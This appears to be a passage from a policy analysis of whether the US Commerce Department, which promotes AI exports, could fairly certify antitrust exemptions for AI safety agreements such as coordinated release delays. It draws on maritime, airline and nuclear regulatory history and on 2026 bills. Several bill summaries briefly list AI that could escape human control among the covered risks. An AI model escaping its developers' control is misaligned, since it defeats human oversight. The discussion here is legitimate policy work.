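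President Trump's Executive Order 14320, signed on 23 July 2025, is more plainly promotional. CyberScoop quotes it as aiming to spread American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" around the world and secure "continued technological dominance". The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* likewise describes a race the country intends to win. These are the president's goals, but Commerce has to carry out the order.

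### The AI export programme

Commerce runs the resulting export programme through the International Trade Administration, which also handles export certificates. Companies form consortia that can each supply a complete AI system, including chips, data tools, models, security and applications. A foreign health ministry, for example, could buy a diagnostic tool together with the computing power to run it. An American "anchor member" leads each consortium, and a company may join more than one.

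The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) offered selected groups introductions to foreign officials, support in particular deals, priority in export licensing and referrals for federal finance. It guaranteed none of these, and the companies still have to win customers. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) described the benefits as especially attractive because of reported licensing backlogs and staff departures at Commerce. If officials process selected groups' applications first, other exporters may wait longer.

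The Secretary of Commerce chooses the groups after consulting the State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office. They consider whether a proposal follows the programme's rules, advances the order's goals, protects national security and has adequate cybersecurity. They have no fixed scoring formula and may weigh these criteria differently for each proposal. Competition among American companies is not one of the criteria. That makes sense for a sales programme, but it gives Commerce no practice in the kind of judgement a certifier needs. Applicants for export certificates, by contrast, are entitled to approval if they meet four standards about competition.

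Commerce received 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, the International Trade Administration confirmed in *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel of the Commerce Department said in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) that this was about three times what officials had expected. He called the competition with China "a race America has to win".

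In November Commerce selected 33 consortia led by 19 companies, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Officials may have rejected the other 45 applications, combined some of them or left them for later, so a refusal rate can't be calculated from these numbers. A second route, for groups formed around a particular foreign sale, was due to open on 30 November.

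Microsoft is one of the anchor members and one of the developers that let the center test their unreleased models. Different offices do the selling and the testing, but both belong to Commerce. If the center found a serious danger in a model in a Microsoft package, the department would have a harder time selling that package abroad.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned against using the programme to approve deals that the industry would pursue anyway. They wrote in June, before Commerce had selected anyone, so they were not judging the 33 groups. But the export certificates carry the same risk, because an office that measures its success in exports has little reason to turn away a company that doesn't need its help.

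### No offer of export certificates

Commerce does not appear to have suggested that members of the AI programme apply for export certificates. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program* (2025) asked the public 28 questions, including how companies should form and govern the groups and what federal help they would find useful, but none concerned antitrust. In its call for proposals six months later, the agency warned that joining a group "does not confer antitrust immunity" but did not mention the certificate. The Department of Commerce's *FAQs* for the programme do not mention it either, and the department's *AI Consortia* page refers companies to its general website for other export assistance.

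Most of these groups may have little use for a certificate. A chip maker and a hospital software company sell different things, so an agreement to sell them together raises fewer antitrust concerns than an agreement between rivals. But two competing model developers could join the same group, and they would have reason to seek a certificate's protection if they wanted to set a common price abroad. The International Trade Administration would then review the antitrust application of a group it was also promoting.

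The warning about immunity is a point in Commerce's favour. The department wanted companies to join and could have left the antitrust position vague, but it told them they remained responsible for obeying the law.

### Licences, payments and shares

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security decides who may export advanced chips, which gives the department bargaining power over chip makers and the companies that build data centers abroad. A small cloud company with a license application pending might hesitate to object to a safety agreement that Commerce officials favored. Officials could also make a certificate conditional on something unrelated, such as a promise to build a data center in the United States. There is no evidence of such a trade over antitrust protection, which Commerce cannot yet offer for safety agreements.

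The government has, however, asked for money in connection with chip licences. In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent went to the government, and said that Commerce was working out the details. The percentages do not show how much the government has collected.

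The government also became a shareholder in the chip maker Intel, which announced on 22 August 2025 that the government would invest $8.9 billion for a 9.9 percent stake. The money came from federal awards that Intel had not yet received, including $5.7 billion under the CHIPS Act, a semiconductor subsidy law that Commerce administers. Under the announced terms, the government would have no seat on Intel's board and would vote with the board on most matters.

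The Intel stake gives the government only a weak reason to oppose a coordinated delay. If developers trained fewer models, data centers might order fewer processors, but Intel also sells processors for many other uses.

The payments on Chinese sales could matter more, because a government with a share of those sales has a reason to let them continue. American developers could stop training for six months without affecting how many chips Nvidia sold in China, and Chinese developers could use those chips to catch up in the meantime. That would make the delay less useful and give officials a stronger argument for refusing it.

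The export programme could create further financial interests. In its 2025 request for comments, the International Trade Administration listed loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance among the possible forms of federal support. Agencies outside Commerce control much of this money. If one of them lent to a consortium, the government would want the consortium to deliver its products on time so that it could repay the loan. Selection in November gave companies access to such support but did not itself provide any.

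### The claim about blocked releases

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's blueprint for federal regulation, makes the claim without giving examples.

The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer partly fit the description. But Fable 5 was already available when the government acted, so its release was not blocked. These cases are better evidence of unclear criteria than of a regular practice.

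Commerce's responsibility is also uncertain. It formally imposed the restrictions on Fable 5, but it did so during a dispute among people close to the president, so it may only have put someone else's decision into legal form. It is not clear which officials delayed GPT-5.6.

ARI nevertheless suggests that Commerce could lead the government's safety examinations. Under its blueprint, examiners would apply published federal standards, and courts would promptly review any emergency order to stop a model. ARI evidently believes Commerce's promotional role does not disqualify the department if the law limits its discretion.

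### Too lenient or too strict

An official who wants American AI companies to succeed might approve some safety agreements too readily and refuse others too quickly.

Suppose four of the largest developers agree on a common test that costs several million dollars per model. A smaller developer cannot afford it and loses customers who require a test result. An antitrust official would ask whether a cheaper test could detect the same dangers. A Commerce official might care more about having an American standard to promote abroad, one of the aims of the 2025 order. In that case, the leading companies would get their certificate even though the agreement would harm the smaller developer and its customers.

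The same Commerce official would probably find a coordinated delay much harder to approve. The center's tests had put two recent Chinese models only about six to eight months behind American ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-month American delay could erase most or all of that lead. Foreign customers might also buy a Chinese system instead of waiting.

An official could refuse a delay on these grounds without being biased. If a Chinese company were about to release an equally dangerous model, the American delay would achieve less, though it might still give software makers time to repair weaknesses. A careful official would estimate both the danger and the likely Chinese response. Bias would be more likely if the official treated any Chinese gain on American companies as decisive without considering how much the delay would improve safety.

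The applicants for a delay would be leading American AI companies, and Commerce might approve the delay to please them. It would be more likely to refuse if it cared more about keeping the American industry as a whole ahead. The companies do not all want the same thing, as their disagreement over Amodei's waiver showed.

Given its present duties, Commerce would probably approve information sharing and common tests readily but refuse most coordinated delays. Certificates would then go to the agreements with the least antitrust risk rather than those that most need protection. This prediction depends on current policy, which a president could change after reaching an understanding with China or coming to fear AI more than Chinese competition.

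Requiring the Justice Department to concur, as the export law does, would guard against only one of these errors, because Justice could block a harmful certificate but could not make Commerce issue a useful one.

### The case for an interested judge

Commerce's interest in selling AI could also make it more careful about safety. The Federation of American Scientists argues that unpredictable behaviour by AI systems erodes public trust and discourages people from using them. A hospital will not want an AI medical assistant that gives harmful advice, and a company will not trust its money to an AI agent that might waste it. One serious accident could damage sales for every American developer. If Commerce wants exports to last, it therefore has a reason to support agreements that prevent accidents.

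This argument works best for dangers that customers can see. Hospital staff may notice bad medical advice, but they are unlikely to know that the same model helped a stranger plan an attack. The victims of that attack may never have bought an AI product, so protecting them might not increase sales. Because trust depends on what people know, an official could also protect it for a while by keeping a bad test result secret, although nobody has shown that the administration restricted the center's publications for this reason.

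Commerce's knowledge of the industry is a stronger argument for making it the certifier. Its staff deal with chip makers, model developers and foreign buyers, so they can judge whether a foreign competitor would quickly fill the gap left by a delay. An antitrust agency would need time to learn this, and it might misunderstand the technical claims. But Commerce could share its knowledge by advising another decision-maker.

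The Federation's proposed laboratory would have more freedom than a government office to hire experts and do independent research. But the conflict would remain, because Commerce would sponsor the laboratory, and its work would include supporting export promotion as well as identifying security risks.

### The dispute over Megaspeed

Commerce sometimes restricts the companies it promotes. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to stop Chinese companies from avoiding chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data center that will give Chinese companies more than a fixed amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly the output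 of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

The rule could reduce Nvidia's sales, so it is some evidence that Commerce can act against a powerful American company. But BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce might not have issued it without pressure from them.

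*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier. The scandal concerned an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. According to *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (UA.News, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of entities suspected of smuggling American technology to China. Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell demanded that Lutnick explain why Commerce had not acted after a classified warning about the company in May. President Trump defended Lutnick, saying relations with China were good and that he understood both sides.

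If Commerce failed to act because it wanted to protect Nvidia's sales, its interest in promoting American companies changed a decision, but the public facts do not establish that motive. Officials may have doubted the warning or been waiting for an investigation, and Trump's remarks suggest that they may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with China. Bessent's statement shows that other agencies wanted stronger action, but not who prevented it or why.

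Investigators could learn more from the warning, any staff recommendation to list Megaspeed, and the reasons officials gave for rejecting it. They could also compare how quickly Commerce acted on similar warnings about companies that bought little from American suppliers. If Commerce usually acted on those within weeks but waited months over a major Nvidia customer, Cantwell's suspicion would be much harder to dismiss.

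## What happened when other agencies both promoted and cleared an industry

Commerce has combined promotion with antitrust clearance before, on a larger scale than in its export office. From 1950 to 1961 it housed the Federal Maritime Board, which subsidised American shipping lines and approved agreements between competing lines. American importers and exporters paid the freight rates that these agreements set. The Board is therefore a closer precedent for certifying AI safety agreements than the export certificate, which cannot cover conduct that substantially harms the American market.

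### The Federal Maritime Board

Shipping lines on the same route have long set freight rates together through associations called conferences. The Shipping Act of 1916 allowed this if a federal agency approved the agreement, and approval exempted the lines from antitrust law. Section 15 of the Act covered agreements to fix rates, pool earnings, divide cargo or regulate sailings. Lines that agree to sail less often are restricting output, so the agency could approve something quite close to a coordinated delay. Congress had accepted that competition without such agreements could become destructive enough to ruin the carriers, as the D.C. Circuit recalled in *Aktiebolaget Svenska Amerika Linien v. Fed. Mar. Comm'n* (1965). (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington.)

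President Roosevelt had moved this power to a bureau of the Commerce Department in 1933, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *FMC's 50th Anniversary*, and it later passed to an independent Maritime Commission. By 1950 that commission also owned 2,200 ships, employed 5,500 people and spent about $162 million a year, mostly on promoting and running the merchant fleet.

In a message to Congress published by the Truman Library (1950), President Truman blamed the Maritime Commission's troubles on its having two different jobs. He said that judging agreements and rates required a board that could deliberate independently, while building, selling and chartering ships required a single executive. He gave most of the promotional work to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through a new Maritime Administration. But the new Federal Maritime Board, also in Commerce, both approved agreements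 and awarded subsidies.

The subsidies made up the difference between American and foreign costs. Operating subsidies helped shipping lines pay their crews and other running expenses, and other subsidies helped them buy ships from American yards. The government could recover part of the operating subsidy from a line whose profits were high enough, so high freight rates could save public money while hurting customers.

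Truman included several safeguards. The Board had three members with four-year terms, no more than two from the same party. The Secretary could give the Board general policy guidance on subsidies but could not choose who received them, and Truman promised that the Board would regulate independently. However, the Board's chairman also ran the Maritime Administration, and the two bodies shared one staff. Truman considered this efficient because the same lawyers and ship designers could work for both.

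In the 1950s, the Federal Maritime Board heard a case that involved both of its jobs, subsidising shipping lines and approving agreements between them. Some American lines that received operating subsidies had joined pooling agreements, including one among eight lines that carried Colombian coffee. The Board had to consider whether the loss of competition under such agreements should affect the size of the subsidy. A line that faces less foreign competition arguably needs less public help. But to reduce the subsidy for that reason, the Board would have had to emphasise the harm to competition from agreements of a kind it approved.

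The Board also lost an important case in the Supreme Court. A conference of seventeen shipping lines, which carried goods from Japan, Korea and Okinawa to the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, wanted to charge less to customers who promised them all their cargo. Isbrandtsen, an American line outside the conference, had been undercutting them. When the Board approved the plan, Isbrandtsen went to court, and both the Attorney General and the Secretary of Agriculture took its side. The Court ruled in 1958 that the plan was an unlawful way to stifle outside competition. The Justice Department can now veto export certificates, but it had no veto over the Board's approvals, so it had to fight this one in court.

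The ruling put thousands of similar contracts in doubt. More than half of the 113 conferences serving American ports used them, with the Board's "tacit or express approval", according to a Senate account quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *H. Kempner v. Fed. Mar. Comm'n* (1963). Congress quickly passed a temporary law to protect the existing contracts. The Board had misread the statute, but Congress was willing to tolerate its policy.

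### The House inquiry and the separation of 1961

An antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Emanuel Celler, investigated the shipping industry from 1959 to 1961. It found that shipping lines had made secret agreements without submitting them for approval, paid hidden rebates to favoured customers and tried to drive out independent competitors. It also criticised the Board for doing little to discover or stop these practices.

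The subcommittee and the Board together listed 236 possible violations. By the end of June 1962, the Board's successor, the Federal Maritime Commission, had referred 24 of these to the Justice Department, started formal hearings on another 19 and begun writing general rules to deal with 32 more, according to its *First Annual Report* (1962). Some of the rest were already too old to prosecute.

Much of this misconduct took place outside the approved agreements. An agency can review every application carefully and still miss what the applicants do elsewhere. If Commerce certified a common AI test, for example, it would also need a way to learn whether the developers were using their meetings to discuss release dates.

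The subcommittee's final report appeared on 12 March 1962 (Monthly Catalog, *Ocean freight industry*, 1962), but President Kennedy had already acted on the findings of congressional committees. In his *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 7 of 1961* (1961), he wrote that mixing regulation with promotion had diluted responsibility and led to "serious inadequacies, particularly in the administration of regulatory functions".

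Kennedy abolished the Board in August 1961. He left subsidies and promotion with the Secretary of Commerce, who he thought could best coordinate them with other economic programmes. He moved regulation, including the approval of agreements, to a new Federal Maritime Commission outside the department. The president could remove its five members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, according to the JFK Library's *Government Reorganization*. Commerce thus lost a power over shipping similar to the one certification would give it over AI.

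Kennedy was arguing for his own plan, and he did not explain in his message how subsidies had affected any particular approval. The Board would have had much the same record if its only problem had been too few investigators. Still, Truman had expected a guarantee of independence to be enough even with a shared chairman and staff, and eleven years later Kennedy concluded that the arrangement had failed.

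### Whether approvals became stricter

The Commission approved 107 new agreements in the fiscal year that ended in June 1962, of which 87 merely arranged for one line to transfer cargo to another. It approved 88 the following year, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Annual Report* (1963). The number in force grew:

| Type of agreement | June 1962 | June 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences and rates | 131 | 142 |
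| Joint services | 63 | 63 |
| Pooling | 42 | 35 |
| Sailings | 24 | 32 |
| Cargo transfers and other cooperation | 440 | 465 |
| Total | 700 | 737 |

Pooling declined, but agreements on rates and sailings increased, so separation did not produce a sudden rise in refusals. These totals don't show how strict the Commission was, because it could have refused the worst proposals or made applicants narrow them. A fair test would compare how the Board and the Commission handled similar applications.

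Other evidence points more clearly to a change in enforcement. In its first year, the Commission's staff examined more than 3,000 sets of conference minutes, questioned over 700 items, and persuaded the lines to correct 73 practices that could have led to violations. The Commission also ruled against lines that had fixed rates to South and East Africa without filing their agreement.

But Congress had also changed the law. Amendments that took effect in October 1961 let the Commission refuse agreements contrary to the public interest and required conferences to admit qualified lines on reasonable and equal terms. The Commission might have become stricter under these amendments even if Kennedy had left it in Commerce.

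The Commission also faced industry pressure despite its independence. Ten European governments and Japan protested against its proposed rules on filing rates. Between November 1962 and February 1963 the commissioners met representatives of 25 American lines, 30 foreign lines and 19 conferences, but only seven organisations of shippers, the customers who paid the rates.

The Commission eventually refused some valuable arrangements. It struck down two rules of the transatlantic passenger conferences. One barred the member lines' travel agents from selling tickets for nonmember lines, and the other required a unanimous vote to raise agents' commissions. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in 1965, but the Commission reached the same conclusion and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1968. Under the Commission's test, lines proposing a restraint that conflicted with antitrust policy had to show that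 it met a serious transportation need, secured important public benefits or served a valid purpose of the Shipping Act. This shifted the burden to the lines, since under the 1916 Act the agency had needed a reason to refuse.

The Commission also ordered some carriers to cancel conference rates that it found unreasonably high. The carriers challenged its power to do so in *American Export-Isbrandtsen Lines Inc. and Others v. Federal Maritime Commission* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1970).

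The Commission was not always so strict. It approved a deal that would have put the world's two largest container shipping companies under one parent, R. J. Reynolds Tobacco. It required the two companies to keep competing with each other, but that would have been hard to enforce between subsidiaries with one owner. The deal never went through. On appeal, an opinion by Judge MacKinnon of the D.C. Circuit held that the Commission had no power to approve it.

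The industry later won back much of what it had lost. Under the Shipping Act of 1984, agreements normally take effect 45 days after filing. To block one for reducing competition, the Commission must persuade a court that the agreement will probably raise costs or reduce service unreasonably. Separating the functions had made shipping's regulator more independent, but Congress could still reduce its power.

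### Antitrust immunity for airline alliances

The Transportation Department exempts some international airline alliances from antitrust law. It also helps negotiate air treaties and wants American airlines to do well abroad, so it too has a dual mandate. When reviewing an alliance, officials may weigh lost competition against other public benefits, which makes their test closer to what a certifier of safety agreements would need than the test for export certificates is.

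Under the statute, the department first decides whether an agreement would substantially reduce competition. If so, it must refuse approval unless the agreement meets a serious transportation need or achieves important public benefits, which can include foreign policy benefits. There must also be no reasonably available alternative that does materially less harm to competition. The department then decides whether the public interest requires immunity and grants only as much as the airlines need to go ahead.

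The question about alternatives would be useful for AI. Officials considering a six-month coordinated delay would have to ask whether a three-month delay or better safeguards on each model would reduce the danger as much.

The department inherited this power, along with power over mergers between American airlines, when Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the old airline regulator, at the end of 1984. In 1986 it approved Northwest's merger with Republic and TWA's with Ozark despite the Justice Department's objections. Congress gave the Justice Department authority over domestic mergers starting in 1989 but left international alliances with the Transportation Department, partly because they were tied to treaties.

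Open skies treaties gave the Transportation Department another reason to approve airline alliances. In 1992 the Netherlands signed one with the United States, which removed most government limits on flights between the two countries. A few months later, the department granted antitrust immunity to an alliance between Northwest and the Dutch airline KLM. Other governments could see that opening their markets might earn their airlines immunity too. Travellers gained from open skies, but refusing immunity now had diplomatic drawbacks unrelated to the alliance's effect on fares.

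In 2009 the Justice and Transportation Departments disagreed about the Star Alliance. Continental wanted to join United, Lufthansa and other members in setting fares and schedules under antitrust immunity. Justice warned that fares would probably rise on nonstop routes where the partners competed, and it doubted that they needed such broad immunity to offer the benefits they promised. The airlines replied that partners who shared revenue could sell each passenger the most suitable flight, because none would lose by sending a customer to another. They also wanted to compete on equal terms with SkyTeam, a rival alliance that already had immunity. Transportation approved the application but excluded several overlapping routes from the immunity.

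The Justice Department's objections narrowed the immunity but did not stop it. One approval can also make the next harder to refuse, as the airlines' point about SkyTeam shows. If Commerce certified a safety agreement among three developers, other developers might ask for the same protection even if their own agreement did less for safety.

### What immunity did to fares

Economists have studied airline alliance fares more closely than anyone has studied the prices of certified exports. In theory, cooperation lowers some fares and raises others.

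Suppose travelers must take one airline to Amsterdam and another on to Nairobi, and no other airline serves either route. If the total fare is F dollars, 1,200 − F people will travel. Assume the flights cost nothing to run. When the airlines set their fares separately, neither considers the customers its high fare drives away from the other. Each earns the most by charging $400, so the trip costs $800 and 400 people travel. If they set one fare together, they earn the most at $600, and 600 people travel. The fare falls by 25 percent, and combined revenue rises from $320,000 to $360,000.

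Fares can rise when two airlines that fly the same nonstop route begin to set fares together. Before that, each has a reason to undercut the other, because a passenger needs only one of them.

In *The Price Effects of International Airline Alliances* (2000), Jan Brueckner and W. Tom Whalen tested both predictions with a government sample of tickets. After allowing for other differences between the trips, they found that alliance partners charged about 25 percent less for connecting trips than unallied airlines did. They also estimated that an alliance between former competitors would raise fares by about 5 percent on nonstop routes between the partners' main airports, but this result was not statistically significant, so the true effect could have been zero or considerably more than 5 percent.

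Airlines can cooperate on connecting flights in some ways without antitrust immunity, so a study of alliances in general doesn't isolate the effect of immunity. *Antitrust Immunity and International Airline Alliances* (2011), by Justice Department economists William Gillespie and Oliver Richard, focused on what immunity added. It found that fares on nonstop transatlantic routes were higher where fewer independent airlines competed. It found little sign that alliances' lower fares on connecting flights depended on immunity.

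A later study, published in 2017 by Robert Calzaretta, Yair Eilat and Mark Israel of the consulting firm Compass Lexecon, was more favourable to the airlines. *Competitive Effects of International Airline Cooperation* found that connecting fares were lower when airlines cooperated under antitrust immunity. It found no significant increase in fares on nonstop routes where the airlines overlapped.

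The studies find that alliances can help connecting passengers, but they differ on whether immunity is necessary and whether it harms nonstop passengers. Researchers could not assign immunity at random. Airlines choose their partners, and they may choose routes where costs were about to fall anyway. AI agreements would be harder to study because researchers cannot observe the price of an unreleased model and would have only a few agreements to compare.

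The Transportation Department has sometimes moved to deny or withdraw antitrust immunity. In November 2016 it proposed to reject a venture between American Airlines and Qantas, which together dominated flights between the United States and Australia, though it approved a revised application in 2019. In January 2024 it proposed to end the immunity of Delta and Aeromexico. It was willing to act against a large American airline in that case, but its main aim was to enforce a treaty after the Mexican government restricted access to Mexico City's main airport.

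### Three agencies responsible for safety

Some better-known agencies both promoted an industry and regulated its safety. None of them granted antitrust protection, so their histories can only show how a dual mandate affects judgements about danger.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, critics showed that it had played down doubts among its own experts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to another agency. But after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new regulator still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

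The Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to promote air travel and keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people, and the Transportation Secretary, who oversaw the agency, soon publicly defended the airline's safety. Congress removed the duty to promote air travel later that year. This did not reduce the agency's dependence on the manufacturer's knowledge, and it relied heavily on Boeing's own employees to certify the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

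The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. A strict inspector could therefore delay government revenue. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Within weeks, the Interior Secretary began dividing the service into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue.

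These cases are well known because something went wrong, and presidential commissions don't investigate agencies that balance their duties without an accident. To learn how often dual mandates fail, researchers would need to compare every agency that has one with agencies that only regulate, and account for how dangerous each industry is. Without that comparison, the accidents show that an agency with a dual mandate can neglect safety, but not that the mandate makes neglect more likely.

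### Why one goal tends to win

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the law professor Eric Biber explains how this neglect could arise. An agency with several goals has limited time and money, and its managers will tend to favour the goals on which others can easily judge them. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made a similar argument about employees in 1991. If an employer rewards workers for output but can't measure quality well, a stronger reward for output can make the product worse, because the workers spend less time on quality.

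The Maritime Board could easily count subsidised ships, but not the competition that an agreement prevented. Commerce can similarly report exports with ease, but it would find it much harder to show that a safety agreement had prevented an accident or that a bad agreement had kept a new company out of the market.

Political support strengthens this effect. Rachel Barkow, also a law professor, argues in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that a regulated industry usually has more money, information and access than the people regulation is meant to protect. One of her examples is bank regulators, who had to keep banks financially sound and also protect their customers. Fees and loans that hurt customers could make a bank more profitable, and so apparently sounder. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the regulators mostly neglected customer protection. Congress later gave much of that job to a separate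 consumer agency.

Barkow also warns that formal independence is not enough. A commission whose members the president cannot easily remove may still depend on the industry for information or on hostile legislators for money. Its officials may hope to work for the companies they regulate. The Maritime Commission's later history fits this warning, since carriers could still appeal to Congress.

Keeping some goals in one agency has advantages. When the same information serves two goals, separate agencies may duplicate work or keep useful facts from each other. A single agency can also see a trade-off that two specialists would miss. For example, an official who knows both ships and freight markets may realise that a proposed limit on sailings would leave a port without service. Combining goals works best when progress on one also advances the other, or when outsiders can measure both well enough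 to notice neglect. Sharing a warning about a dangerous flaw would serve both of Commerce's goals, but a coordinated delay would usually put them in conflict.

Biber notes that when an agency is divided, the conflict between its goals becomes a conflict between the new agencies, which a third party such as Congress or the president may have to settle. Dividing the agency can still be an improvement, because an agency responsible mainly for the neglected goal has a reason to gather evidence and object openly. Biber therefore also considers leaving a decision with the original agency but requiring it to consult another agency or get its consent. The Star Alliance case shows that consultation alone is weak, because the Justice Department could explain what it expected to happen to fares, but the Transportation Department decided how much weight to give that.

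## What the 2026 bills provide and how the decision could be divided

Under the main bill in Congress on AI safety agreements, no agency would approve an agreement in advance. Companies that wanted to delay a model together would notify the Justice Department, go ahead, and defend the delay in court if sued. Commerce would have no part in the decision. Other drafts would give Commerce new powers over dangerous models, but apparently not over agreements between competitors.

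### The Schiff–Banks bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would exempt two activities from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information and assistance about certain AI security risks. They could also "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce those risks by delaying or limiting the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Before starting such a delay, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a House version.

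The bill covers AI that could help someone build a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon, disrupt critical infrastructure or escape human control. It also covers AI that improves itself in ways that make these outcomes substantially more likely, and it covers theft and misuse by China or another listed adversary. A delay meant to prevent false election news would probably get no protection.

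The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. If a customer sued over a delay and found an email in which an executive welcomed three more months of sales for the present model, the court would have to decide whether that motive was insubstantial. Almost every delay makes or loses money for the companies, so this question would probably decide many cases. Companies that lost would still owe treble damages, because the bill does not reduce them. The holder of an export certificate, by contrast, starts with a presumption in its favour.

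The companies would not have to prove that the delay worked or that a shorter one would have been inadequate, so a useless delay could qualify if they sincerely believed in it. The delay's effects would matter only if the Attorney General asked a court for an injunction. Even if the companies had proved their good purpose, the court could stop a delay that was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example because a careless developer would take customers from careful ones. But the court could not stop it merely because customers were losing far more than the delay was worth.

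A summary by Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts among the conduct that stays illegal. But the bill's express ban on these applies only to the exemption for sharing information, not to the one for delays. A price-fixing scheme disguised as a delay would probably fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway. A boycott is harder to classify. Several developers might agree to cut off a smaller company's access to their models because its safeguards were poor, and describe this as a limit on use.

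Justice could use the companies' notice only to seek an injunction and would have to withhold it from the public. Withholding it would protect details of dangerous capabilities but would also hide the agreement's existence. A customer waiting for a new model might never learn that its supplier had promised competitors that it would hold the model back. The bill does not provide for Justice to consult the center, although Justice could argue that it needed technical advice to decide whether to seek an injunction.

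### How the text changed

An earlier version gave the antitrust agencies more power. Latta drafted it in June 2026 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Companies would notify both the Attorney General and the FTC, and would lose the exemption, without a court's agreement, if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". In the July bill, the FTC has no role, and the Attorney General has to persuade a judge.

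Latta's amendment also covered less, because it protected exchanging information and assistance for "coordinating strategies" to delay a model but did not expressly protect an agreement to carry out the delay. On 13 July, Schiff and Banks used almost the same words in an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. Their amendment is printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), after the unrelated resolution of that name. Ten days later, they added protection for agreements. The later text therefore gives companies a clearer right to act together, with the agencies losing some of their power to object.

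The bill has not become law. Both versions went to the Judiciary Committee of their chamber, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) and *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026). In September NDTV Profit carried a report, based on one unnamed person, that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. Neither report establishes that the exemption will be in the final version, which negotiators were still working on when the trade publication Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. If it is left out, the sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress in January 2027.

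They may find support there. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Whitesides also co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation. But President Trump, who can veto a bill, has opposed new limits on AI.

### Drafts that would give Commerce safety powers

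Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a broader safety law. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist as saying that the Commerce Secretary could require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a release. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the proposal the most likely route to legislation in 2026 but reported that the senators disagreed about how far to go.

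Anthropic has circulated its own draft. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with Commerce would regularly review the largest developers and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. To stop a model, Commerce would have to go to a federal judge in Washington and show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend a model, even if Commerce was reluctant to act against an American company.

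In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan first released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* describes the draft as 270 pages long, with a three-year ban on certain state AI laws. According to ArcaMax, it would also extend the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, including its antitrust protection, through fiscal 2035. The extension matters because the 2015 law may already cover some of the information AI developers exchange, and political objections have held up a long-term renewal.

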